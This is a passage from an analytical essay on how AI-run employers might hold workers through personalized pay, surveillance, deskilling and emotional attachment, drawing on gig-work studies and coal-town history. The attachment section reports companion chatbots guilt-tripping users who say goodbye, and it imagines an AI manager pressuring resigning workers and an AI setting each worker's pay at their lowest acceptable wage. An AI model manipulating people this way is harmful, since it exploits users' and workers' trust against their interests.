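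Advice is probably the easiest role to separate, because workers can get it elsewhere at little cost. Lawyers already can't represent both sides of a dispute. A similar rule could stop an AI employer from advising its workers on whether to quit, borrow or bring a claim against it, and require it to refer them to someone independent. The worker could then ask another company's AI about the $20 job. If the employer supplied the phone and the internet connection, the law would also have to stop it from blocking that AI or reading the conversation.

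## Control that software adds

A coal company usually paid everyone working the same seam one rate per ton, partly because it could not tell which miners would have worked for less. Software can estimate the lowest pay each person would accept, based on the offers they have taken and refused. It can also monitor workers for a whole shift, take over the tasks that kept their skills fresh, and make them feel guilty about leaving.

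### One wage or five

Suppose five workers each produce 20 an hour and, depending on their outside options, would accept wages of at least 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. If the employer has to offer everyone the same wage, it earns most by offering 14. Three workers accept, and it earns 6 from each, or 18 in total. At 12 or 16 it would earn 16, and at 10 or 18 only 10. The first worker gains 4 over their outside option and the second gains 2.

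An employer that knows the lowest wage each worker will accept can pay exactly that. It hires all five workers and earns 30, and none of them is better off than without the job.

| | One wage of 14 | Individual wages | Individual wages, none below 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers hired | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Employer's earnings | 18 | 30 | 24 |
| Workers' total gain | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Half of the employer's extra 12 comes out of the first two workers' pay. The other half comes from hiring two people who did not work there under the single wage. More people work and they produce more, but the employer keeps the whole benefit.

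A minimum wage of 14 would give the first two workers their gain back, and the other two would keep their jobs. A ban on individual wages would also restore the gain, but the employer would go back to hiring three people. But the minimum has to be close to the wage the employer would otherwise have offered everyone. A minimum of 7 would change nothing in this example.

Setting a separate wage for each worker also makes lock-in more profitable. In the earlier example of a hundred workers whose costs of leaving ranged from zero to $4,000, cutting everyone's wage from $20 to $18 drove away fifty. An employer that knew each worker's cost of leaving could cut each wage by the most that worker would accept. The average wage would again be $18, but nobody would leave.

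### How an app learns what people will accept

The law professor Veena Dubal calls such pay "algorithmic wage discrimination". *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) draws on her several years of fieldwork with on-demand workers. In *The House Always Wins*, Dubal describes one of them, Domingo, who was one trip short of the 96 he needed for a $100 bonus from Uber. In other weeks he got no bonus offer, though his friends did.

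A bonus like this works like a stay-or-pay clause under which the worker owes the full amount until the last day. With ten trips left, a $100 bonus adds $10 to the value of each. With one trip left, a driver who stops for the night loses the full $100, and Uber's software controls when that trip arrives. Fieldwork of this kind shows how workers experience such pay, but not whether the software gives smaller offers to people who would accept less.

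*Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala 2026), a preliminary study of Uber, includes a model of how the software could learn what pay a driver will accept. In the model, a driver who accepts the company's first offer shows that they would work for that amount or less, so later offers to that driver fall. Drivers who foresee this can turn down early offers to seem choosier.

Suppose a driver who would work for 10 gets an offer of 14. The driver gains 4 by accepting, but every later offer may then be 10. Refusing gives up the 4, but the driver comes out ahead if the next two offers are also 14. Someone who needs gas money that evening can't afford to refuse, so the method probably works best on the poorest drivers.

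### What happened to drivers' pay

In the simplest test, seven drivers sat in one room in West Hollywood with their phones on a table. Gardner reports in *Here's What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers In the Same Room* that Uber offered several of them the same ride 46 times, and the pay offered differed 29 times, by an average of 12 cents. Lyft's offers differed on 31 of 32 rides, by an average of $1.54. Because the drivers were together, their distance from the passenger can't explain the gaps. But the test doesn't show that the lower offers went to drivers who would accept less, and Uber's average gap of 12 cents is less than 1 percent of what a typical trip pays.

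Kala's study is much larger and covers 1.9 million trips by 647 American drivers from 2021 to mid-2025. In 2022 Uber replaced its fixed rates per mile and minute with algorithmic pay in 31 of the 46 states covered. Compared with the other 15 states, the change cut pay by about $1 a trip, or 6 percent. Pay also became more unequal between drivers doing similar trips. Drivers who rejected fewer offers took larger cuts. A driver whose rejection rate was 10 percentage points lower lost another 11 cents a trip, or about $14 a month for someone who makes 130 trips.

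These results point in the same direction as the five-worker example, but the effects are small and uncertain. The study's simplest estimate of the average cut is 76 cents, with a margin of error that includes no cut at all. Drivers also waited 1.7 minutes less between trips. On the sample's averages, a driver earned $16.22 for a 16-minute trip after a 17-minute wait, or about $28.90 an hour. With $1 less pay and the shorter wait, the driver would make about $28.60 an hour, 1 percent less. Passengers paid $2.88 less per trip, so they gained more than drivers lost.

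British drivers seem to have done worse. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers, who had used their data-protection rights to get their records from the company. Uber introduced variable pay in London in February 2023. Over the following year, average pay per hour logged in fell 14 percent after inflation, from £22.20 to £19.06. Excluding waiting time, hourly pay fell only 3 percent, so most of the loss came from longer waits. Of 114 drivers who worked throughout the two years around the change, 93 earned less per hour afterward.

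The drivers had volunteered through a campaigning organization and may have had more trouble with Uber than most. They said that Uber had recruited many new drivers around the same time, which would lengthen waits under any pay formula. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new pay system from the effects of such changes.

In Kala's data, drivers who rejected few offers lost most, whereas the British drivers who kept or raised their hourly pay tended to accept slightly more offers than the rest. These findings can both be true, because accepting a poorly paid trip lowers pay per trip but shortens the wait. Uber pays drivers differently for similar work, and its chief executive has told investors that it aims to offer "the right trip at the right price to the right driver". The evidence that it pays least to drivers who would accept the lowest pay is suggestive,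 but no study has found it taking close to the whole gain.

### Pay through the choice of jobs

A platform can favor some workers without changing anyone's pay rate. Chen, Luo and Yuan (2023), in *Driving the Drivers*, studied a large Asian ride-hailing company that paid all drivers by the same fare schedule. Each driver's score was the sum of points earned over the previous thirty days, mostly for working long hours and working at times the company chose. Drivers with higher scores got priority when the company assigned trips. Favored drivers earned 8 percent more per hour because they got more requests, waited less and had fewer cancellations.

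Drivers who spend a month with a rival come back with a score of zero, so the system penalizes them for trying one. The researchers estimate that without the system, another 10 percent of drivers would switch to flexible schedules. Scrapping it would at first reduce the total benefit to drivers, passengers and the company by 7 percent, because too few people would drive at busy times. Once fares had adjusted, the loss would be 1.4 percent. The company could therefore get most of what it gained from tying drivers to its schedule by charging more at busy times instead.

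Experienced workers can also end up worse off than new ones. In *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of Indian gig work, one interviewee said workers often complain that newcomers get more orders and better pay. A single interview is weak evidence, but an employer that can vary pay would have a reason to favor newcomers. They can still easily go elsewhere, while people who have bought a motorbike and built up a rating will put up with worse terms.

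### Nurses who bid for shifts

American hospitals and nursing homes now fill some shifts through apps such as Clipboard Health and ShiftKey. The Roosevelt Institute's *Uber for Nursing* (2024) reports on interviews with 29 nurses and nursing assistants who use them. One, called Ashley in the report, earned an average of $23 an hour and paid $6 in fees per shift, which would take 75 cents off her hourly pay on an eight-hour shift. She wasn't paid for the time she spent bidding for shifts or reporting errors in her wages.

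Fortune reports that workers on Clipboard Health can bid for a shift, and the lowest bid wins. An auction can lower pay without any personal data. If the five workers in the example bid for one shift and knew each other's limits, the first would win by bidding just under 12 and still gain almost 2. But a record of many such bids would show the company the lowest pay that worker will accept.

LPE Project's *Nursing on Demand* reports that two nurses may get different pay from the same app for the same hour in the same hospital. Companies may set rates using a worker's past pay, how often they bid, or even their credit card debt, according to the paper. Interviews with nurses can show that pay differs but not which data the software used, so the use of debt data is only suspected. Fourteen of the 29 nurses interviewed said they could not make a living without on-demand work. Refusing low offers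 to seem choosier would be a serious risk for them.

Some companies set pay by group instead. Mindrift, which hires people to train AI models, bases its rates partly on the cost of living where each worker lives, according to Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025). The local cost of living is a rough guide to what pay people will accept. Mindrift has about 10,000 people in its online community, many of them waiting for tasks, so it can easily replace anyone who finds the rate too low.

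There is less evidence about ordinary jobs. Dubal and Wells (2026) use a fictional composite, Elena, whose base rate falls from $35 an hour to $31.40 in two weeks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026), personal data affects pay less visibly in most workplaces, through automatic deductions, edits to time records and rules about who qualifies for a bonus. An AI employer could use personal data to set pay just by asking applicants what they hope to earn and offering each of them slightly less.

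### Laws on pay set from personal data

Fordham Law News reports that this kind of personalized pay is generally legal in the United States unless it breaks minimum wage or discrimination law. Making gig workers employees would give them a minimum wage but would not end the practice, because companies could still personalize any pay above that minimum. Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* argues that the minimum is low and often doesn't cover waiting time.

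Colorado came closest to a ban. Its legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited employers, with some exceptions, from using data on workers' personal characteristics or behavior to set individual wages. To use an exception, an employer would have had to tell workers before hiring them what data the employer considered and how (Colorado General Assembly, *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting*). Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill on June 2, 2026, objecting that it was too broad and could punish stores for offering discounts (Kim, Tonsager and colleagues, 2026, *Colorado Governor Vetoes Overly Broad Algorithmic Pricing and Wage Setting Bill*). These objections concern prices, so a bill limited to wages might have a better chance.

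Some states have restricted personalized prices (Miller, 2026, *Colorado governor vetoes surveillance pricing bills as other states enact bans*). Such a law protects workers only if it also covers wages.

Efforts to make pay transparent have made more progress. A 2024 Colorado law requires ride-hailing companies to show drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it. Organizers used *FairFare* (2025), a tool that pools drivers' records, to support the campaign for the law. In their data, customers paid an average of $24.71, of which drivers received $13.60, or 55 percent, before tips. British drivers could not easily make this comparison, because Uber had stopped showing them the fare and barred them from asking passengers.

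Lyft changed its own rules on how much drivers earn from each fare and how much of the split they can see. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) presents such changes as an alternative to minimum pay laws. But averaging a driver's share across trips can be misleading. Suppose a driver gets £9 of a £10 fare and £24 of a £40 fare. The shares are 90 and 60 percent, which average 75 percent, but the driver received £33 of £50, or 66 percent. Similarly, in the British data, Uber's average cut stayed at 25 percent while it took more from expensive trips. A guaranteed share should therefore apply to a driver's total fares, though even then it would not pay for time spent waiting.

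Old labor law provided more useful transparency about pay. From 1891, British textile employers had to give pieceworkers written details of the work and the rate, so a weaver could calculate what the mill owed her. Miners could similarly have the weighing of their coal checked. Fordham Law News reports that IBM agreed to show a union in Japan the 40 categories of data behind its AI-assisted pay decisions. That list is useful for spotting discrimination, but workers can't use it to check their pay. A modern equivalent of the 1891 rule would give workers the pay formula and their own data, or require a fixed rate card like the one Uber abandoned.

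The European Union's directive on platform work requires platforms to explain the automated systems that affect workers' earnings, including the main factors those systems use. It doesn't require platforms to pay everyone the same rate.

### Watching the whole shift

A miner who loaded coal by hand might see his foreman once a day. *Employee Monitoring and Your New AI Supervisor* (Arnet, 2026) reports that almost 80 percent of American companies now use monitoring software, and 55 percent monitor the tone and content of calls or emails. Some of this monitoring is as simple as recording when people arrive, but AI makes it possible to review everything else too. Luna, for example, reacted to a single camera image.

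In the earlier model of effort, an employer that caught one slacker in four had to pay a premium of $4 an hour. If it caught all of them, the premium would fall to $1. Perfect monitoring could save the employer $3 an hour, but it would also make the job less worth keeping.

Studies disagree about how monitoring affects effort. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) followed 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Revenue rose by about 7 percent, mainly because existing staff changed how they worked. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) found the opposite in a Chinese phone factory. When researchers hung curtains around some production lines, output there rose by 10 to 15 percent, because workers could use faster methods they had been hiding from managers.

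The effects of electronic monitoring on performance may cancel out on average. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined many earlier studies and found almost no link between the two, but monitored workers had slightly more stress and slightly less job satisfaction. Monitoring can also weaken good habits. Staats and colleagues (2017) studied hospitals that tracked hand-washing electronically. Staff washed their hands more often while the system was on, but when hospitals turned it off, the rate fell below its original level.

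There is less research on quitting. Batt, Colvin and Keefe (2002) surveyed American telecommunications companies and found higher quit rates where electronic monitoring was more intensive. Those companies may also have been worse employers in other ways, which could explain the difference. But if monitoring does drive people away, a company that relied on it heavily would have a reason to make quitting harder.

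### Rules on monitoring

On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed two laws on workplace surveillance, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). One generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. The other, AB 1883, bans AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems. Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026) says AB 1883 covers video, audio, location and biometric tools but exempts some industries. New California laws normally take effect the following January, so these two probably don't bind employers yet.

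Under AB 1883, an AI employer could not use a worker's voice to detect anxiety about money. It could still infer that anxiety from how quickly the worker accepted a low offer, because the law targets emotions, not bargaining. The law also does not restrict ordinary tracking of keystrokes and work pace.

Few rules govern electronic monitoring of workers. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that there are "literally no rules of the road" for it, which is a slight overstatement. California makes warehouses disclose their quotas and bans quotas that leave no time for breaks. New York has required employers to give written notice of monitoring since 2022, though notice does little for a worker who has no other job to go to.

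Europe has stricter rules. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The platform work directive also forbids platforms from processing data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting data when workers are not working.

The old labor laws offer little help here because they dealt with human supervisors, who could watch only so much. The closest American precedent is the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which bars most private employers from giving workers lie-detector tests. Like AB 1883, it bans one intrusive method of finding out what a worker is thinking. The 1988 law worked because a polygraph is easy to recognize. Cameras are harder to regulate this way because the same camera can be used to detect theft or fear, depending on the software.

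### Skills that fade or fit one system

A tool that helps workers do their job better can leave them less skilled when they work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 percent in the three months after, a drop of about a fifth.

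The fall is more striking because the doctors were experienced. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use the tool, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

Losing unaided skill ties workers to an employer only if other employers lack the AI tool they rely on. A doctor who needs the AI can move to any clinic that has it. An AI employer that kept its system to itself would be harder to leave. Suppose a worker could once earn $20 an hour elsewhere but has lost enough unaided skill that other employers now offer $18. The current employer can cut pay to $18 without needing an exit fee, a debt or a rule against leaving to keep the worker.

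Other skills are useful only inside one system. An Uber driver learns which trips pay well, but that knowledge is little use at a delivery company. A change in the software can also make it useless. Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on each year's trips and used it to predict the next year's pay. The 2021 model explained 84 percent of the variation in 2022 pay, but the 2022 model did worse in 2023 than guessing the average. The 2023 model explained 89 percent of the variation in 2024 pay.

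The collapse in 2023 may exaggerate what drivers lost, since a model trained on 2017 trips still predicted 2023 pay quite well. Uber had also changed how it recorded some payments in 2022. If drivers' knowledge did become useless, they would have had less to lose by leaving, but Uber's hold on them would have returned as they learned the new system.

An employer can also copy its workers' skills. Arnet reports that in April 2026 Meta began extensively recording employees' computer activity to train AI agents, and that it added 30-minute breaks from the recording after staff objected. Workers whose employer can reproduce what they know have less bargaining power, even if they are as skilled as before.

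Practice is the obvious remedy for fading skills. In 2013 America's aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because pilots relied so heavily on autopilot. In most other jobs, no law requires employers to provide such practice or to teach skills that are useful elsewhere. An apprentice's contract used to oblige the master to teach the whole trade. Without that duty, a master could have kept a boy for years on one task that qualified him for no other job.

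### Attachment

The best evidence that software can hold people emotionally comes from studies of companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance. The people studied are users rather than employees, and they can stop at any time without losing income. The findings therefore show what a chatbot can do when a user is leaving, but they don't show how many workers it would keep in a job.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps. In roughly four in ten cases, the chatbot tried to delay the user, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. One of the six apps never did this, so companion apps don't have to work this way.

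The researchers then tested such replies on 3,300 American adults. After saying goodbye, people who got the most effective replies chatted up to 14 times as much as people who got a plain farewell. Most people probably stop soon after a plain farewell, so this may mean only a few extra minutes. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, and the pushier replies made them more inclined to give up the app.

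Attachment can also build up over weeks. In a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 people, those who used a chatbot most each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the dependence. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, enough users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

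An AI manager that remembered a worker's birthday and asked after a sick parent might be a better boss than many people have had. By the test used for company housing, this friendliness is part of what the job provides, and workers expect to give it up when they leave. Guilt that the manager stirs up when someone resigns is a barrier to leaving. If a worker would pay $500 to avoid the resignation conversation and expects to stay 1,000 hours, the guilt is worth 50 cents an hour to the employer.

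Some employees in Japan pay an agency around 20,000 yen to hand in their resignation, often because they fear that their boss will pressure them to stay. An AI manager could apply the same pressure to every worker who tried to leave, and learn from each attempt which words worked best. The backlash in De Freitas's experiments suggests that gentle appeals would keep more people than desperate ones.

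The law protects people from manipulative software mostly as consumers. *Gig Companies Are Manipulating Their Workers. Dark Patterns Laws Should Step In* points out that rules against manipulative design don't cover the workplace. California and New York regulate companion chatbots, mainly by requiring them to disclose that they are machines and to respond safely to users who mention suicide. California's law exempts bots that a business uses only for its own operations, so it probably doesn't cover an AI manager. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but a worker would struggle to prove that staying in a poor job was significant harm.

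Under the older doctrine of undue influence, courts can cancel a contract that one person obtained by abusing another's trust. A worker who signed up for another year at lower pay after an emotional appeal from an AI manager might rely on it. It wouldn't help someone who had signed nothing and just kept turning up for work. A rule could do more for that person by letting workers resign with a form and forbidding the AI to reply with anything except the date of their final pay.

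## What ended the old arrangements, and whether workers could organize against an AI

Many labor laws did little for years after they passed. British employers evaded the Truck Act of 1831 for half a century, and Southern states kept finding new ways to jail people who quit in debt. Yet these arrangements have mostly disappeared from Britain and the United States, so something besides statutes must have helped.

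Legal reform worked fastest where the law itself had created the barrier. Wages rose in Britain after Parliament stopped jailing workers who quit, and in the Emirates after the government dropped the no-objection certificate. Company stores and houses, which depended on ownership and distance instead, lasted until miners had unions, cars or other jobs, or until the mines no longer needed them.

### The end of the company town

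Most coal miners in southern Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains still lived in company towns in the early 1920s, according to Boyd. Companies were still building such towns around 1930, when the Pocahontas Fuel Company opened its camp at Bishop, Virginia. *Now Mining Coal is for the Big Boys* (Engel 2015), a thesis that draws on interviews with former residents, describes how companies in the same county sold their houses between the mid-1950s and the early 1960s. The company stores stayed open for years after the sales began.

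The car was perhaps the biggest cause of the decline, according to *The Rise and Fall of Company Towns* (Singh, 2023). A miner with a car could live in one town and work in another, or drive around looking for a better mine. But the timing fits poorly, because the number of cars in the United States almost tripled during the 1920s, yet companies kept their houses for another 25 years or more. Bad mountain roads and family poverty may explain part of the delay.

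The growth of unions better fits the timing of the old arrangements' end. In June 1933 the National Industrial Recovery Act promised workers the right to organize, and miners joined the United Mine Workers in huge numbers within months. The textile industry's code under the act called company ownership of workers' homes "feudal and repugnant to American principles". The Supreme Court struck the act down in 1935, but the Wagner Act restored the right to organize later that year, and union membership tripled over the next eight years. The economist William Boal told Singh that West Virginia became "99.9 percent unionized".

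A company could then no longer keep the union out by evicting union supporters, so owning their houses was less useful to the company. The architectural historian Margaret Crawford, whom Singh cites, links the sale of the houses to the unions' new strength.

Miners organized in 1933, when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed and miners had almost nowhere else to go, so better job offers can't explain this change. Federal relief helped, because officials decided that year to support strikers' families if they were in need. A company that stopped a striker's credit at its store could no longer rely on hunger to end the strike.

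The Second World War gave many miners somewhere else to work. Average hourly pay in coal rose 38 percent, from 99 cents in 1941 to $1.37 in 1946, while consumer prices rose by about a third. But the Jewell Ridge Coal Corporation also had a new way to keep its miners during the labor shortage, because it helped them avoid the draft. One of them, Bernard Nearhood, recalled that the superintendent could threaten to withdraw this help if a man looked for work elsewhere.

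Many company towns ended because the jobs disappeared. In Gary, West Virginia, which belonged to U.S. Steel, coal production fell by 28 percent between 1955 and 1960, and the workforce fell by 38 percent. With output per worker unchanged, the drop in production would have reduced employment by 28 percent, so it explains roughly three-quarters of the job losses. Machines probably explain much of the rest. By 2020 only 772 people lived in Gary, and although their landlord no longer had power over them, there was hardly any work.

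Debt on Southern farms followed a similar course. The Supreme Court ruled against peonage in 1911 and again in 1944, but planters lost most of their hold on tenants only as factories hired Black Southerners and machines took over the cotton harvest. Machines picked about a tenth of American cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970.

Of these causes, the right to organize probably did the most to end the coal companies' power over their tenants. Cars made company housing unnecessary, and the loss of jobs emptied the towns that were left. Laws on scrip mattered less, because companies had mostly stopped requiring miners to shop at their stores by the 1920s, well before the federal minimum wage law.

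### How well competition protected miners

Fishback (1998), in *Operations of "Unfettered" Labor Markets at the Turn of the Century*, looked beyond company stores and housing to how well American labor markets worked around 1900, before most modern regulation. In a passage that Bet On It quotes, he places them about three-fourths of the way from complete failure to smooth operation, a fraction based on judgment rather than measurement.

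The main evidence that miners were mobile is how often they left their jobs. In 1921, coal mines recorded about 115 departures a year for every 100 workers, almost the same rate as manufacturing firms had several years earlier. Marketplace's *In a company town, how much power does the company have* (2024) cites a 1923 report in which miners from company towns quit twice as often as workers in other industries. The two figures may be compatible, because the first includes layoffs as well as quits and the comparison groups differ.

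Boal (1995), in *Testing for Employer Monopsony in Turn-of-the-Century Coal Mining*, used data on nonunion West Virginia mines from 1897 to 1932 to estimate how far operators could hold wages below the value miners added. The gap was modest in the short run and very small in the long run. Railroads carried passengers as well as coal, so miners could leave even remote camps.

Pay and hours also improved with little help from the law. Fishback cites estimates that real hourly earnings in manufacturing grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1900 to 1914 and 2.3 percent a year from 1914 to 1930, a total rise of about 77 percent. The average workweek fell from about 59 hours in 1890 to 48 in 1929, though few states regulated men's hours or wages.

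Some of the laws that did pass followed what better employers were already doing. Those employers often supported child labor and safety laws because the laws imposed the same costs on competitors that had not yet changed. The laws still mattered to those competitors' workers.

Labor historians reply that being able to change camps is a poor measure of freedom. A miner who moved might find that the new camp also had a company store, company housing and a deputy paid by the operators. In Logan County, West Virginia, mine owners paid the sheriff to have union sympathizers assaulted, according to Singh. Ronald Eller, a historian Engel discusses, argued that mountain people had lost their ancestors' "independence and self-determination" to the coal companies. John Gaventa argued that operators even influenced what miners thought they could demand.

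Many former residents would object to this picture. Jo Russ, who moved to the camp at Amonate in 1948, said that her cousins on a farm had less and worked harder. But these camps were among the best, and Russ arrived after the union had won.

The death rate is a stronger reply. Boal told Singh that at one point about three miners in 1,000 died at work each year, and that unions cut the rate by around 30 percent. At the higher rate, a miner who worked for 20 years had almost a 6 percent chance of being killed, and a union would have reduced that to about 4 percent. Unions prevented deaths that competition had not, even though miners could change employers.

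Boal also found a very large gap between union and nonunion wages by the mid-1920s. This is consistent with his finding of little monopsony power, because nonunion operators could compete with one another for miners and still pay much less than a union would have won.

Fishback doubts that companies built houses mainly to defeat unions, because strikes were common everywhere, yet many coal districts had little company housing. This is a good argument about why companies built the houses, but it doesn't address how they used them during strikes.

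### A model of coercion

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) explains why a better outside option for the worker can make an employer give up threats altogether. In its model, a single employer decides how much to spend on coercion, such as guards, a friendly sheriff or locked-away passports, and then offers a contract to a single worker who has no savings.

A worker who refuses the contract gets the outside option minus whatever harm the employer can inflict, so the contract only has to match that. If the outside option is worth 10 and the employer can inflict harm worth 4, an offer worth 6 is enough. An exit fee works in much the same way, but the worker faces it after taking the job.

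The employer can't observe effort directly, only whether the work succeeds. It therefore pays for success and punishes failure. The pay it must promise for a success is

success wage = extra pay to induce effort + outside option − threatened harm

The extra pay is (1 − *a*)*c*′(*a*) + *c*(*a*), where *a* is the chance of success, *c*(*a*) is the worker's cost of effort, and *c*′(*a*) is how fast that cost rises with *a*.

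A threat of 5 lowers the success wage by 5, but the employer saves that money only when the work succeeds. It saves 2.5 on average if the worker succeeds half the time, and 4 if the worker succeeds 80 percent of the time. Threats are therefore worth more to an employer that demands more effort. They also reduce what the employer must pay for hard work, so coercion and effort reinforce each other.

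Suppose the extra pay is 7 for ordinary effort, which succeeds half the time, and 16 for hard effort, which succeeds 80 percent of the time. A threat of 5 costs the employer 3.5 to maintain. The table gives the employer's average profit.

| What the employer chooses | Outside option 1, success worth 31 | Outside option 2, success worth 31 | Outside option 2, success worth 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary effort, no threat | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
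| Hard effort, no threat | 11.2 | 10.4 | 12.0 |
| Ordinary effort, threat | 10.5 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Hard effort, threat | 11.7 | 10.9 | 12.5 |

In the first column, neither hard effort nor a threat raises profit by itself, but together they raise it from 11.5 to 11.7. If the outside option improves from 1 to 2, the employer does best without the threat, because the success wage has risen and an employer that demands hard effort has to pay it more often. The worker's position then improves by 6, from −4 (the outside option of 1 minus the threat of 5) to 2.

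In the third column, the product becomes more valuable, so hard effort is worth more and the threat becomes profitable again. A boom can therefore increase coercion, as may have happened when British employers prosecuted more workers in good years and when Jewell Ridge used the draft against its miners.

A labor shortage can therefore encourage coercion by raising the price of what workers produce, or discourage it by raising what they could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest this is why serfdom weakened in Western Europe after the Black Death, when peasants could move to towns, but later grew harsher in Eastern Europe as population fell. Eastern landlords sold grain to the West at good prices, and their peasants had few towns to flee to.

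One employer's threats can also lower the outside option of another employer's workers. If half the people who escape end up with another coercive employer, an average harm of 2 lowers everyone's outside option by 2. This may help reconcile Fishback's evidence with Boyd's. Miners in southern West Virginia moved easily from camp to camp, but the district was full of similar camps, so they had few better places to go, and incomes there stayed far below those in Illinois.

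The model assumes that the worker and employer have already met, so employers do not compete to attract workers. It fits a migrant who has just arrived at a remote camp better than someone comparing offers at home.

### Why better exits tend to last

In the first column of the table, a law that raised the cost of the threat from 3.5 to 3.8 would also stop it, because the employer's profit from using it would fall to 11.4. But the employer would still want a threat and would look for a cheaper one. Truck masters, for example, responded to the ban on paying wages in goods by lending wages in advance. When workers have a better outside option, the employer has less reason to use any kind of threat, which is probably why remedies that make it easier to leave tend to last. These remedies also need less policing, since the employer gains less by evading them.

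But they are not permanent. Employers can weaken workers' outside option with blacklists or non-compete clauses, and a recession can also weaken it.

The model predicts that AI could increase coercion in two ways, though no one has tested this on AI employers. Suppose an employer's software doubles what a worker produces but is unavailable anywhere else. The work becomes more valuable while the worker's outside option stays the same, as in the third column. If AI also takes over many of the jobs the worker could have moved to, the outside option gets worse too.

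Coercive employers also have a particular reason to invest in tools that raise workers' productivity inside the job more than outside it. Workers, by contrast, gain more from learning skills that other employers want than from getting better at using one company's system.

### Strikes against an AI

Workers with no better offer can still strike together if the employer needs them. An AI manager doesn't get tired or hungry during a strike, but its business can run out of money. Andon Market cannot open without human staff, and if they all stopped work, it would still owe $7,500 a month in rent. If the $26,247 on the tablet in December was its remaining balance, that would cover three and a half months of rent.

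Luna's best answer to a strike would probably be to hire replacements. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1938, American law has allowed employers to permanently replace workers who strike over pay. Luna drew more than 100 applicants for its first job, and an AI recruiter could interview all of them in one day. The staff would have much more leverage if their work took months to learn.

Robots limit what a strike can win even before they replace anyone. Suppose ten couriers earn $200 a day each, and the employer loses $10,000 a day when they strike. If a robot could do one courier's work for $400 a day, the employer wouldn't pay a courier more than that for long. Once the robot's cost fell to $150 a day, a strike would just lead the employer to replace the couriers sooner.

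Before that point, automation can make the remaining workers more powerful, and their leverage may be greatest shortly before they lose it. If software and robots do everything except one step that needs human hands, the few people who do it can stop the whole business.

While it still had leverage, the United Mine Workers made a 1950 agreement that accepted machines in the mines and required operators to pay 30 cents per ton of coal into a fund for miners' pensions and medical care. Because the payment depended on tons rather than the number of miners, a company couldn't escape it by replacing men with machines. Workers at an AI employer could similarly ask for a share of revenue that would continue after they had gone. Those payments would shrink if the business declined, and the miners' fund had to cut benefits around 1960 when coal sales fell.

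A law can also produce a contract without a strike. On November 13, 2026, an arbitrator set the terms of the first union contract for Amazon's own employees in North America, which covers about 800 people at a warehouse in Delta, British Columbia. According to a statement from their union, Unifor, *Amazon workers in Delta win first union contract in North America* (2026), hourly pay will reach $29 and severance will be up to 18 weeks' pay. At $29 an hour and 40 hours a week, 18 weeks' pay is $20,880. Severance makes dismissal less frightening but doesn't help a worker who wants to quit.

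Amazon's software closely directs and tracks warehouse work, so this contract is a useful test of organizing under algorithmic management. UE (2026), an allied American union, reports that the province's labor board had ordered Amazon into binding arbitration in August. Workers at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island, New York, voted for a union in 2022 and still have no contract. U.S. federal law requires the company to bargain with the union but not to agree to a contract.

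Even binding arbitration can't make an employer stay. In January 2025 Amazon announced it would close all its warehouses in Quebec, where workers at one site had unionized the year before. The company said the union was not the reason. An AI employer that runs an app instead of a warehouse could leave a province overnight.

### Checking the scales

Miners paid by the ton had to trust the company's scale, so they fought for the right to elect someone to check it. This checkweighman stood beside the company's weigher and recorded every load, and the miners paid his wages. Suppose a scale is rigged to read 5 percent low, and each of 200 miners loads ten tons a day at 50 cents a ton. Each man loses 25 cents a day, and together they lose $50. A checkweighman who earned $3 a day would cost each of them a cent and a half.

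Britain's first law on the subject, in 1860, required miners to choose a checker who already worked at the mine, so owners could get rid of an honest one by firing him. Later laws corrected this.

This remedy should work well against an AI employer. Software can recalculate every payment in seconds, and the elected checker could also use an AI. The difficulty is getting the checker access to the pay formula and the records behind it. The checker would also need protection from dismissal.

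A checker could easily verify a fixed rate, but would have to run tests to find out whether the system fairly chose who would get a job. If a test showed the system offering $18 to an invented worker with no debts and $16 to an otherwise identical one who owed money, the union would have clear evidence of personalized pay.

Workers can do some checking on an employer without its permission. From around 2009, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk used an independent site called Turkopticon to rate the clients who gave them work. Workers could rate AI agents in the same way, but an agent would easily escape a bad rating if it could open a new account under another name.

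### Cooperative stores and strike funds

In 1844, workers in Rochdale, England, opened a shop that sold unadulterated goods at ordinary prices and shared the profits among its customers. Thousands of cooperatives copied it. They gave workers a way to avoid the company store, but many sold only for cash, so families that depended on credit until payday couldn't use them. In a coal camp, the company could also refuse to give a cooperative a place to build.

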